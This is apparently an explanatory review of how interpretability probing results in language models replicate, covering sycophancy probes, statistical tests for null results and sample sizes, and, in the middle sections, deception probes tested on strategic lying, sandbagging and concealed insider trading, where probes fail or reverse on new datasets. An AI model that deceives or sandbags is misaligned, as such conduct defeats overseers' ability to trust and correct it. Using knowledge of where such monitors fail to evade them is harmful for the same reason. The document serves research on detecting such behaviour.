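Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every attention head in their eight models and found no signal that was missing from the hidden states. The best of 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.650, just below the 0.655 threshold that corrects for searching so many heads. Genadi and colleagues had studied the same model, so architecture cannot explain the disagreement, but the two studies' designs differ in several ways.

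| | Genadi and colleagues | Aamir and Bin Adil |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions | 568 from TriviaQA |
| Material for the probe | Dialogues that include the second answer | The exchange up to the point before the second answer |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUROC on held-out questions |
| Intervention | Shifts selected heads or layers along a direction | Removes a direction from the hidden states at every layer |

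The second row is probably the most important. In Genadi and colleagues' examples, the second answer often opens with an apology or a statement that the user is right. If the probes used activations from that answer, they could be detecting that the model had already begun to give way, which is much easier than predicting that it will.

The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. Genadi and colleagues' probes worked well on the hidden states as well as on attention heads, and their main claim is that the heads are the best place to intervene. Aamir and Bin Adil never altered individual heads, so their scan does not test that claim.

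### Labels that change with numerical precision

Even the same model can produce different labels when a researcher runs it again. Computers can store a model's numbers in 32 bits, or in 16 to save memory and time. Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model both ways and compared the grades for each exchange. Grades from the two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16, matched those from the 32-bit run on 88.4% and 89.6% of exchanges. A small rounding difference can change one word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

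The changed labels are correct, because the model really did behave differently. Problems arise when a researcher pairs labels from a run at one precision with hidden states from a run at another. If both outcomes were equally common and 11.6% of the labels changed at random, a true AUROC of 0.778 would appear as 0.71, barely above the gate. The drop would be smaller if the changes were mostly in borderline cases, which is likely. Two teams that each take their labels and hidden states from a single run avoid this mismatch, but they may still end up with different matched questions.

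Grading adds further uncertainty. One author graded 200 exchanges without seeing the judge model's verdicts and agreed with it on 81%. All 200 came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, so the check does not show whether the judge was equally reliable on the larger models that passed the gate.

### Deception probes in five smaller models

Probes can also perform similarly in two models until they are tested on a different dataset. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions had AUROCs above 0.90 in both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers trained a probe on one kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other, the AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama. Transfer between datasets is also central to the work on deception.

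The original deception study is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Using Llama-3.3-70B, they trained one probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on roleplaying scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026). The tests included sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, and concealing insider trading (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). The published AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

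The result replicates on the original model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.963 for the instruction-trained probe on the roleplaying data, which matches the original result. On Qwen3-32B, however, the best version of the probe reached only 0.791, even after a search over ten training instructions and every layer.

In August 2026, a replicator tested related probes in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and two from Gemma. The replicator first recalculated the nine original AUROCs from the released scores and got exactly the published values. The replicator then ran the 70B model's responses through the smaller models, so the text and labels were the same for all five. There were 287 roleplaying dialogues, 171 about insider trading and 932 from sandbagging tests. The replicator trained a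 separate probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

On held-out dialogues from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. The probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging scored far below 0.5:

| Model | AUROC, roleplaying to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
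| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The replicator cautions that these results do not show that the 70B findings are wrong or that all deception probes fail. The experiment differed from the original in more than model size. The small models had not written the responses, so the labels describe the 70B model's deception, not theirs. The replicator averaged hidden states over the whole response, including reasoning that the original study had excluded from its scores. The 8B model's AUROC within the roleplaying data was 0.9365, slightly below the 0.94 minimum the replicator had set before running the transfer tests.

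### Reversed rankings

Low power cannot explain scores like 0.157. An underpowered test of a useless probe gives scores scattered on both sides of 0.5. With 512 honest and 420 deceptive sandbagging dialogues, the null standard deviation is 0.019, so nearly all chance scores would fall between 0.46 and 0.54. Even the highest of the five scores is about 12 standard deviations below 0.5. These probes consistently gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

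The average of 0.468 hides this pattern. Without the five reversed scores in the table, the other 25 average about 0.52. Changing the sign of the reversed probes would raise their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but someone monitoring a new kind of behaviour would need labelled examples of it to know the sign was wrong.

A reversed ranking also differs from a badly placed threshold because changing the threshold can't fix it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a probe trained on one form of user pressure was right only about half the time on another form when it kept its original threshold. But it still ranked the new examples well, with scores of 0.79 to 0.82, so a new threshold would restore much of its accuracy.

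The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than five independent replications, because all five models were given the same responses, and a quirk in that data could have reversed every probe. The replicator later found such a quirk in the sandbagging data. Most of the deceptive answers were to questions about hazardous knowledge, while most of the honest ones were to general-knowledge questions. The source of the question alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained and tested on this dataset scored 0.99 to 1.00, even in the 1B model, but they may have been detecting the topic.

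The reversal also depends on which tokens the probe uses. In the follow-up, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.221 when the replicator averaged over the whole response and 0.577 when the replicator averaged over only the last four tokens and retrained the probe to match. Replacing each response with a standard sentence stating the chosen answer raised the whole-response score to 0.428 but lowered the four-token score to 0.385. Removing only the formatting tags made little difference. Format affects the result but does not fully explain the reversal.

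### The same model, a different result

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the same roleplaying data in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging. They also averaged over the response. Their AUROC was 0.606, compared with the replicator's 0.157. Both results come from the same model, so architecture and model size cannot explain the gap. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had identified as the best for transfer, while the replicator used a layer about a quarter of the way through the network. The two studies also scaled the hidden states differently.

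Yoo and Skapars trained a probe directly on the sandbagging data, using only 100 directions taken from the roleplaying data, and it scored 0.869. Those directions therefore contained information that separated the sandbagging labels, but the roleplaying probe had learned a direction that made poor use of it.

The role of layer choice is less certain in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar trained probes on answers to factual questions, given under honest or deceptive instructions, and tested them on cases where a model contradicted its own beliefs. The AUROC was 0.217 in Gemma 3 1B, 0.215 in the 4B model, 0.753 in the 12B and 0.147 in the 27B. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not help, so Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception have different representations. But the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Before any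 change of layer, the 27B model's transfer scores average 0.42 in one table and 0.60 in another that should describe the same tests.

Another of Kumar's experiments suggests that a probe's performance depends heavily on the layer it reads. When the 27B model wrote in styles the probes had not been trained on, such as a pirate's, a probe at layer 27 scored 0.485 on average, while one at layer 34 scored about 0.92. A researcher who had looked only at layer 27 would have concluded that the largest model gave the least robust probes.

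Reversals also occur in the model from the original study. von Klinski and colleagues retrained the instruction-based probe on Llama-3.3-70B, and it had an AUROC of 0.170 on questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The probe had apparently learned to associate truth with obeying instructions, because the two went together in its training data. A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the instructions required false answers, scored 1.000 on the same test. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, from another project on detecting deception, reports that all five linear probes tested had a significant reversal on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

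Model size may still matter in other tests. *Did you lie?* (2026) retrained Apollo's probe for each model and compared it with three other lie detectors on 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When the models were instructed to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The probes were much less reliable on models trained to lie, so the trend for instructed lies does not show how well a probe would detect deception learned in training.

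## Null results: absent effect, weak test or faulty instrument

A probe can find nothing in a second model because the signal is absent, the sample is too small, or some step of the procedure does not work on that model. A narrow interval around chance does not rule out a broken procedure, which can also give a very precise score of 0.50. Researchers check for a broken procedure by running the same pipeline on a positive control, a property they know is present.

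### Testing whether an effect is negligible

An equivalence test reverses the logic of an ordinary significance test: it assumes that the effect is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against that. The standard method uses two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin δ, the smallest distance from chance that would matter. For an AUROC, it might be 0.05.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true AUROC is 0.5 + δ or higher.
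3. Test the hypothesis that the true AUROC is 0.5 − δ or lower.
4. Take the larger of the two p-values. If it is below 5%, conclude that the true AUROC is within δ of chance.

Suppose a probe scores 0.51 on 80 errors and 120 correct answers, with a standard error of about 0.042. The score is 0.95 standard errors below 0.55 (p = 0.17) and 1.43 above 0.45 (p = 0.08). The larger p-value is 0.17, so the researcher cannot call the signal negligible, even though the score is almost exactly chance. The researcher could equivalently check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin of 0.45 to 0.55. It runs from 0.44 to 0.58, so it does not. The same score would pass with a standard error of 0.024, which requires about 280 examples of each class.

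A researcher can also invert the procedure and report the smallest margin that the data support. At the 5% level, this margin is the estimate's distance from 0.5 plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.079 in the example. That is small enough to rule out AUROCs above 0.60, but not an AUROC of 0.55.

A null result can be useful without passing an equivalence test if the interval around its estimate excludes the original effect. This was the case when Aamir and Bin Adil removed the probe's direction from Llama-3.1-8B.

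### A tight bound on what two models report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used an equivalence test to examine whether language models can report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered the model's activations in some runs, left them unchanged in matched sham runs, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007. The 95% interval for d′, a measure of discrimination used in psychology, was 0.0017 to 0.0062. Because this interval excludes zero, an ordinary test would have found a significant ability to detect the changes. But that ability is very small, since the equivalence test bounds the AUROC below 0.5011 at the 5% level and below 0.5015 at p < 0.0001.

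The bound is this tight largely because Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often the model answers "yes" after a real change and after a sham. An AUROC of 0.5007 corresponds to about 16 extra "yes" answers in 11,216 pairs. If half the answers had been "yes", the standard error would have been about 0.0033 and the tightest bound about 0.506. The bound applies only to the yes-or-no answer, because Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence did vary and distinguished real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

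The bound also accounts only for sampling error. Ferrara left out pairs with unreadable answers. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change would have moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.12, far outside the original interval.

Ferrara tested eight models, but all 11,216 pairs came from two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. A separate experiment on all eight produced only 508 usable pairs, and the estimates for individual models were erratic. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had a d′ of 0.53 from 88 pairs. The evidence that the other six models lack the ability is therefore much weaker.

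### Counting prompts instead of test items

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats a non-significant result as evidence only against effects larger than the experiment's minimum detectable effect. This slightly overstates what a null result rules out, because a test with 80% power still misses one in five effects of exactly that size. After the data are collected, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain possible.

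Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf looked in Qwen2.5-14B for a direction that controls this disposition but not the model's ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf deleted a candidate direction from the weights at three layers, measured how far the model's preference for harmful answers fell, and subtracted the fall in its ability to portray bad characters. The difference was −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.14. The interval fits inside the margin of ±0.4 that Nadaf set in advance, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335.

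But the 195 test items for harmful answers contained only 75 different prompts, and the 120 items for bad characters used only 24 different pairs of answers. If items that share a prompt or a pair of answers add no independent information, the standard error roughly doubles. The interval then runs from about −0.58 to 0.38, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 0.68, well above the margin. Nadaf recalculated the interval by prompt, found that it extended outside the margin, and therefore kept only the weaker conclusion that the test had found no selective effect.

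### What a positive control covers

Ferrara ran two positive controls. The first, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to report alterations of this kind, was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the pipeline could register a correct report. The second, a linear probe on the hidden states, detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At later layers, it made no errors on the 48 test states from either model. The ordinary models therefore failed to report information that their hidden states contained. Ferrara did not run these controls on the other six models.

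A badly chosen pass mark can make a sound control fail. Ferrara's original rule required every probe trained on shuffled labels to score within 10 points of chance. The largest deviation from chance tends to grow with the number of shuffles, so a more careful experiment was more likely to fail. The control failed this rule with 5 shuffles, and by a wider margin with 200, although no shuffled-label probe scored as high as the probe trained on the real labels.

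A positive control also tests only the steps it passes through. Nadaf measured how quickly a model's behaviour changes as its weights move along a given direction. The fitted exponent is 2 for an ordinary direction and higher for an unusually flat one, and it was about 2.00 for every direction tested. To check that the fitting program could return a higher number, Nadaf gave it an artificial curve with an exponent of 4, and it returned 4.00. This check did not involve the model. A random direction in the real model gave 2.002, which supports the rest of the procedure, but Nadaf had no direction in the model known to be flat.

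### Missing information or an unreadable format

Finding out why a probe failed can take several experiments. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states represent the option the model is about to reject. Each prompt described a small map with two first moves, A and B, that led along separate paths to different rewards. The model had to name the better move. Sion recorded the hidden state just before the answer and trained a probe to identify which of six places on the map lay two steps along the rejected path.

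Sion first checked whether each model could do the task. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B chose correctly only 61% and 55% of the time on short maps, where guessing gives 50%, so Sion did not probe them. Gemma-4-31B was right on all 60 short maps and on 48 of 60 longer ones.

The main test used 293 pairs of maps from 200 families of related maps, and the probe had to be right on both maps in a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of pairs (95% interval 0.7% to 3.8%), compared with about 2.8% for random guessing. A classifier that used only seven features of the prompt and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. An inability to do the task does not explain the null result. Neither does a small sample, because the interval excludes success rates more than about one percentage point above chance.

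The probe caused the null result. It failed to identify places on the chosen path even when the prompt named them explicitly, although a simple linear probe recovered the model's choice from its hidden states almost perfectly. The original probe represented the six candidate places by fixed embeddings of their random labels, which contain no information about the map. When Sion used the model's hidden states where each label appeared in the input, the probe succeeded on up to 69% of pairs in development data.

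That success could also have come from elimination. Only two places were two steps from the start, one on each path, so a probe that identified the one on the chosen path could select the other. A control that used this strategy succeeded on 82% of pairs.

Sion therefore built a version in which the rejected path forked, and the two maps in a pair differed in which branch led to a reward. The model's choice and the hidden states for the two candidate labels were identical in both maps, so elimination no longer worked. As a positive control, Sion also tested whether the probe could identify the first place on the chosen path from 12 candidates.

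| | Positive control (pass mark 0.80) | Fork on the rejected path (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.399 | 0.479 |
| Different layer, more training data | 0.886 | 0.521 |

The probe failed the control in the first attempt, so the result was not evidence about the rejected path. Sion had chosen the layer by the probe's scores on the fork. Because those scores were close to chance, the choice was nearly random. For the second attempt, Sion chose the layer by the probe's scores on the control. More training data also helped, with accuracy on the control rising from 0.39 to 0.75 as the training set grew from about 220 maps to 850.

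The second null is more informative. The interval for the fork ran from 0.480 to 0.557, so the probe's true accuracy is unlikely to be much above 0.56. The same probe identified which fork of the chosen path continued with an accuracy of 0.756, so it would probably have detected an equally strong signal for the rejected path. An accuracy of 0.52 is still possible, and Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have only about 35% power to detect it. The null also depends on the order of the prompt, since accuracy was 0.703 when the lines that distinguished the forks came before the candidate labels.

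An earlier version of the test could have produced a false positive. Sion had planned to count pairs in which the probe was right on both maps and compare the result with 25%, the chance rate for two independent guesses. But a simulated probe that had no information and always changed its answer between the two maps was right on both in half the pairs, which the planned test would have classified as a real signal every time. Sion noticed the problem before collecting the data and switched to accuracy on single maps, where the chance rate is 50%.

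### Methods that fail on a new architecture

A method that works on one model can fail on another without producing an obvious error. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from research on refusal and moral judgement in four models.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction associated with refusing a request lies within a moral subspace, the space spanned by three directions that respond to moral content. A direction scores 1 if it lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. As a baseline, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations. At the last token before OLMo-3-7B's answer, 95% of these scored below 0.557. The positive control used known moral directions, each held out in turn, which should have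 scored well above the baseline but scored only 0.40 to 0.47. A low score for the refusal direction would therefore not have been evidence that the model represents refusal separately from morality.

The hidden states at that token vary in too few directions for the test to work. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and close to 1 if a single direction has nearly all of it. It was 14.7 at the last token and at least 40 in the text of the request. In a space of about 15 dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace takes up a fifth of the room, and a random direction typically scores about √(3/14.7), or 0.45. A low ratio does not always invalidate the test, however. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was only 9.4, but the positive control scored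 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48. It is therefore better to check the control than to reject every position with a low ratio.

A different problem affected the random baseline in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A few dimensions of their hidden states have far larger and more variable values than the rest. At the positions tested, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the total variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, while the largest share in OLMo-3 was 1.4%. Random directions that match this pattern nearly all point the same way, so they look similar to almost any other direction.

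Suppose a researcher finds two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 in each of three models. The 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen, so the result would be significant in OLMo-3 and appear to fail to replicate in the other two.

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to rescale every number in the hidden state to the same standard deviation. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. It did not change the conclusions for OLMo-3, where the original baseline had worked. An alternative is to remove each number that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. In one test on Qwen, the two remedies gave opposite results. The refusal direction overlapped with the moral subspace more than the controls did after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10), but less than they did after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55).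 Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such a case needs a different prompt format or token position.

This failure affects comparisons between directions, but not the usual test of a probe's AUROC against shuffled labels, because that test uses the same hidden states for the real and shuffled labels. Very large values in the hidden states can still affect probe training, since a penalty on large weights favours them unless the researcher rescales the data.

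Software written for one architecture can also give wrong results on another. Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much each component of OLMo-3 contributed to the refusal direction. The ratio of the summed contributions to the total actually present should have been 1.0, but it was 3.05. Llama and Qwen normalise the input to each component, while OLMo-3 normalises the output, and the calculation had left out the output normalisation. An automatic check missed the error because it required only that the ratio be at least 0.90. With the output normalisation included, the ratio was 0.9999.

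### Comparing layers in models of different depth

A replication also has to use a comparable layer. Layer 24 is 86% of the way through the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B but 38% of the way through a model with 64 layers, so researchers often match layers across models by fractional depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers.

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) swapped hidden states between prompts instead of training a probe. Each prompt contained a passage, a table that paired four languages with letters, and a question asking for the letter that matched the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the hidden states of the last twelve tokens at one layer with those from a prompt in another language. If the new states carried that language, the model should give the letter paired with it in the original prompt's table, which is a wrong answer for the original passage. The effect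 is how much more often the model gave that letter than each of the other wrong letters.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy before the swap | Layers with an interpretable effect | Fractional depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 94% | 36–42 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62 | 97% | 37 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61% | None | – |

The agreement between Qwen and Gemma suggests that fractional depth is the right scale, but the evidence is not strong. Only two of the 12 layers tested in Gemma fall within Qwen's range, but if the effect were equally likely to appear at any of the 12, it would still appear at one of those two by chance about one time in six.

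Llama's low starting accuracy made its results uninterpretable. A swap changes the language but also disrupts the model's processing, so Mazaheri counts an effect as interpretable only if the model can still do the task reasonably well. Gemma's accuracy was still about 75% at layer 37. Llama's started at 61% and fell to 34% or lower at every layer with a significant effect, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At layer 16, which had the largest effect, the published rates imply that Llama gave the right letter 17% of the time, the predicted wrong letter 39%, and one of the other two 44%. More examples would not have helped, because Mazaheri had already used 250 pairs and the swaps would still have disrupted the model's processing.

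The accuracy requirement can also exclude real effects. A successful swap lowers accuracy because it makes the model give the predicted wrong letter. At layer 40 of Gemma, accuracy fell to between 9% and 15%, but the model gave the predicted letter about 70% of the time. Mazaheri attributes this to the swap replacing most of the later computation, but the swap could also have transferred the language more completely.

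The choice of measure can also produce a null result. Mazaheri also tracked how highly the new language ranked among the 248,320 entries in Qwen's vocabulary. On a logarithmic scale, the effect at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times as large as at any layer tested below 36. With percentile ranks, it was only 1.1 to 2.7 times as large, and every interval for the ratio included 1. Percentile ranks barely change near the top of such a long list, since moving from 25th place to first adds only 0.0001.

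The same layer number can correspond to different stages of processing in different models. Reblitz-Richardson altered hidden states to remove the harmful content of a request and measured the effect on refusal. At layer 16, this had a clear effect in OLMo-3-7B and almost none in Llama-3.1-8B. It affected Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, however, which suggests that Llama's refusal was already determined by layer 16. Testing Llama only at layer 16 would therefore have produced a null result. The two models also appeared to differ in whether adding harmful content had a larger effect than removing it. On Reblitz-Richardson's scale, this difference between the models was 1.03 at layer 16 but only 0.26 at layer 12, where the interventions worked in both.

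### Zero successes in 400 trials

Some null results consist of zero successes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

A null result bounds an effect only under the conditions tested. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to argue that a harmful request was acceptable. The model still refused all seven requests, which puts an upper bound of 35% on its compliance rate. In a later experiment, a strong version of the argument changed 6 of 10 refusals.

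A null result from Llama-3.1-405B has a much tighter bound but a similar limitation. It comes from a concept-injection test, in which a researcher adds a vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed a strict version on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. To pass, the model had to report the thought immediately, name it correctly and remain coherent. Another researcher later ran the same test on Llama and recorded no passes in 400 trials.

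Llama passed none of the 400 trials, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 0.75%. If the rate had been 20% throughout, the chance of no passes would have been about 1 in 10³⁸. But the trials were split across two concepts, five strengths and two prompt formats, with 20 trials of each combination, so the upper bound for a single combination is 14%. Testing only two concepts is a more serious limit. If a model could always detect one concept in five and never detect the others, an experiment with two randomly chosen concepts would miss the ability 64% of the time.

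The bound also does not explain why Llama failed. The researcher suspects that Claude gets the ability from Anthropic's post-training. But the Llama experiment also used a compressed 8-bit version of the model and different injection software, and the size of Claude Opus is not public. Strong injections made Llama name the concept, although in incoherent text, so the vectors were affecting its output. A full positive control would require running the same software on a Claude model that passes the test, which only Anthropic could do.

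The result also doesn't show what a probe would find. The test relies on Llama's answers about the injected concept, and in Ferrara's experiment a probe could detect changes that the models failed to report.

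## A replication design that separates sample size, accuracy and architecture

Suppose a team trains a probe on 1,000 questions to predict a language model's errors from its hidden states, then tests it on another 1,000. The model answers 70% of the test questions correctly, which leaves 300 errors, and the probe's AUROC is 0.65. A second team repeats the experiment on a newer model, training the probe on 300 questions and testing it on another 300. This model answers 92% of the test questions correctly, which leaves only 24 errors, and the probe's AUROC is 0.56.

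The null standard deviations are about 0.020 for the original and 0.062 for the replication. The original score is 7.5 null standard deviations above chance and the replication score is only one, so the second team reports a failure to replicate. But the 0.09 gap between the scores is only 1.4 times its standard error. The gap could come from chance, too little training data, a different mix of errors, or a real difference between the models. A larger replication can separate these causes if the researcher plans for each one.

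### Decisions to make before seeing any scores

The researcher first fixes the estimand, which in this example is the probability that the probe scores an error higher than a correct answer to a question of similar difficulty, averaged over the original model's mix of easy and hard errors. Comparing answers only within a difficulty group stops the probe from succeeding just by recognising hard questions, and here it barely changes the null standard deviations. All the AUROCs in the example use this comparison.

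The difficulty ratings should come from models outside the comparison. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) collected answers from about 100 models on each of two question sets. It then fitted item response models, which use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is. With so many models answering, each one has very little effect on the ratings.

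The researcher then chooses the smallest effect that matters. If a probe with an AUROC below 0.60 would be useless for the intended purpose, the replication has to be able to distinguish 0.60 from chance, regardless of the effect the original study found.

Both decisions belong in a preregistration, a dated plan the researcher files before collecting the data. Sion recommends that the preregistration also state which examples are eligible, which simpler explanations the design rules out, the test's null model, and the strongest claim a positive result could support. Sion kept the test set for the first main experiment sealed and used it only once.

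Researchers can still run unplanned analyses if they label them. Merin marks each analysis as preregistered, having a decision rule written before the result, exploratory, or a pilot. One preregistered probing test came out as "unscorable" because its sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Without the "unscorable" label, a reader might have taken the result as evidence that the information was absent.

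A preregistered plan may turn out to have flaws. Aamir and Bin Adil found that some of their prewritten objections made models dispute the wording instead of reconsidering the answer. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. They kept the objections because changing them after seeing the responses would have defeated the purpose of preregistration. Instead, they added a second round of grading and found that, depending on the model, between 50% and 99% of the replies that seemed to withdraw an answer were only disputing the wording.

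An earlier study by Aamir and Bin Adil shows why a pattern found in a pilot needs a fresh test. In their 50-question pilot, the model abandoned its answer in 5 of 24 exchanges with one style of objection and in none of 72 with the others (p < 0.001). The wording offered a plausible explanation for the difference. With about four times as many questions, they found only 9 such cases in 636 exchanges, and those cases were spread over three styles.

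### How many errors to collect

A pilot estimates the new model's error rate. If the model gets 16 of 200 questions wrong, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%, so collecting 300 errors could take anywhere from 2,400 to 6,000 questions. It is safer to continue until the model has made 300 errors than to fix the number of questions in advance. This doesn't bias the test, provided the decision to stop depends only on the error count and not on the probe's score.

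The table compares several rules for choosing the sample size. The first three give about 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Rule | Errors needed | Questions at 92% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the original AUROC of 0.65 | 25 | 310 |
| Detect 0.62, the original effect reduced by 20% | 39 | 490 |
| Detect 0.60, the smallest effect that matters | 56 | 700 |
| Get a 95% interval no wider than 0.10 | 150 | 1,875 |
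| Collect as many errors as the original | 300 | 3,750 |
| Collect 2.5 times as many errors as the original | 750 | 9,375 |

By the first rule, the second team's 300 questions were a reasonable choice, but the rule treats the original estimate as the true effect. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, calculated that if original studies have 50% power and journals publish only the significant ones, replications designed for 80% power have 51%. Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, showed that power falls short even when journals publish everything, because researchers count only the replications of significant results. In Vu's example, where the true effect is 2.5 standard errors, replications designed for 90% power succeed 77% of the time.

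One remedy is to shrink the original effect before calculating power, which *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) illustrates with a 20% reduction. Another is predictive power, which averages the power over the range of effects that the original data support. Micheloud and Held (2020), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, recommend it because the usual calculation does not account for the uncertainty in the original result. Neither remedy is based on the smallest effect that would still matter, so the third rule is better when the researcher can specify that effect.

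Medical statisticians have similar rules for testing a prediction model on new patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events (occurrences of the outcome the model predicts) and preferably 200. They cite one study that tested a model on eight deaths and another that reported a perfect score from a single event. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such minimums as a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size from a chosen confidence interval width. They also allow pilot data in the final sample. In a probing study, this is safe if the researcher has used the pilot only to estimate accuracy.

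The last rule in the table, from Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015), tests whether the true effect is too small for the original study to have detected. The benchmark is the effect the original had only 33% power to detect, and a replication 2.5 times as large has about 80% power to rule it out if there is no effect. In the invented example, the benchmark is an AUROC of about 0.53, which is far too low to be useful, so the rule requires more data than the researcher needs. The rule suits small original studies better. If the original had only 30 errors and 70 correct answers, the benchmark would be about 0.60 and the replication would need 75 errors. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* notes that the 33% figure is arbitrary and recommends using the smallest effect that matters instead.

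The researcher in the example collects 300 errors to compare the two models as well as to detect a signal. Even then, the comparison has 80% power only for an AUROC difference of about 0.07. More data on the new model alone could not bring that figure much below 0.05, because the original AUROC has a standard error of 0.020. Psychologists usually have to accept this limit because they can't add participants to someone else's study, but if the original model is open, the researcher can run it on more questions too.

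### Training data, controls and layers

The probe's training set also has to grow. Matching the original's 300 training errors takes another 3,750 questions, and a learning curve would show whether that is enough for the new model.

Next, the researcher repeats the original experiment on the original model, using the new code and fresh questions. If the AUROC is close to 0.65, the code works and the original finding was probably not a fluke. Without this check, a null result on the new model could mean that the original was a false positive. A positive control on the new model tests whether the code also works there.

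The plan should also state the rule for choosing a layer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a relative depth of 0.7, which in a 28-layer Qwen model means block 19, counting from zero. The software stores that block's output at position 20, so a replicator who read position 19 would get the wrong layer. Relative depth is only a rough guide across architectures. The replicator could instead choose the layer by cross-validation within each model's training set, using the same procedure for both models and leaving the test set untouched.

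### Would the original have failed with 24 errors?

Before collecting new data, the researcher can test the sample-size explanation on the original results. To do this, the researcher draws 24 errors and 276 correct answers at random from the original test set, computes the AUROC, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of AUROCs below the second team's significance threshold of about 0.60 shows how often the original finding would have failed to replicate in its own model.

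In the example, this happens in about 22% of draws. These draws all use the original probe, which had 300 errors in its training set. The second team's probe had only about 24, so a fairer test would cut the original training set to match and retrain the probe for every draw. Suppose this lowers the average AUROC to 0.61. The original now fails about 45% of the time, and about one draw in five scores 0.56 or lower, so the second team's result would not have been unusual even in the original model.

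Collins and colleagues used the same method with records from over two million patients. They fixed the number of events at values from 5 to 1,000, drew 10,000 samples at each, and compared the scores with those from the full data. The confidence intervals for their version of the AUROC became reliable only at about 200 events.

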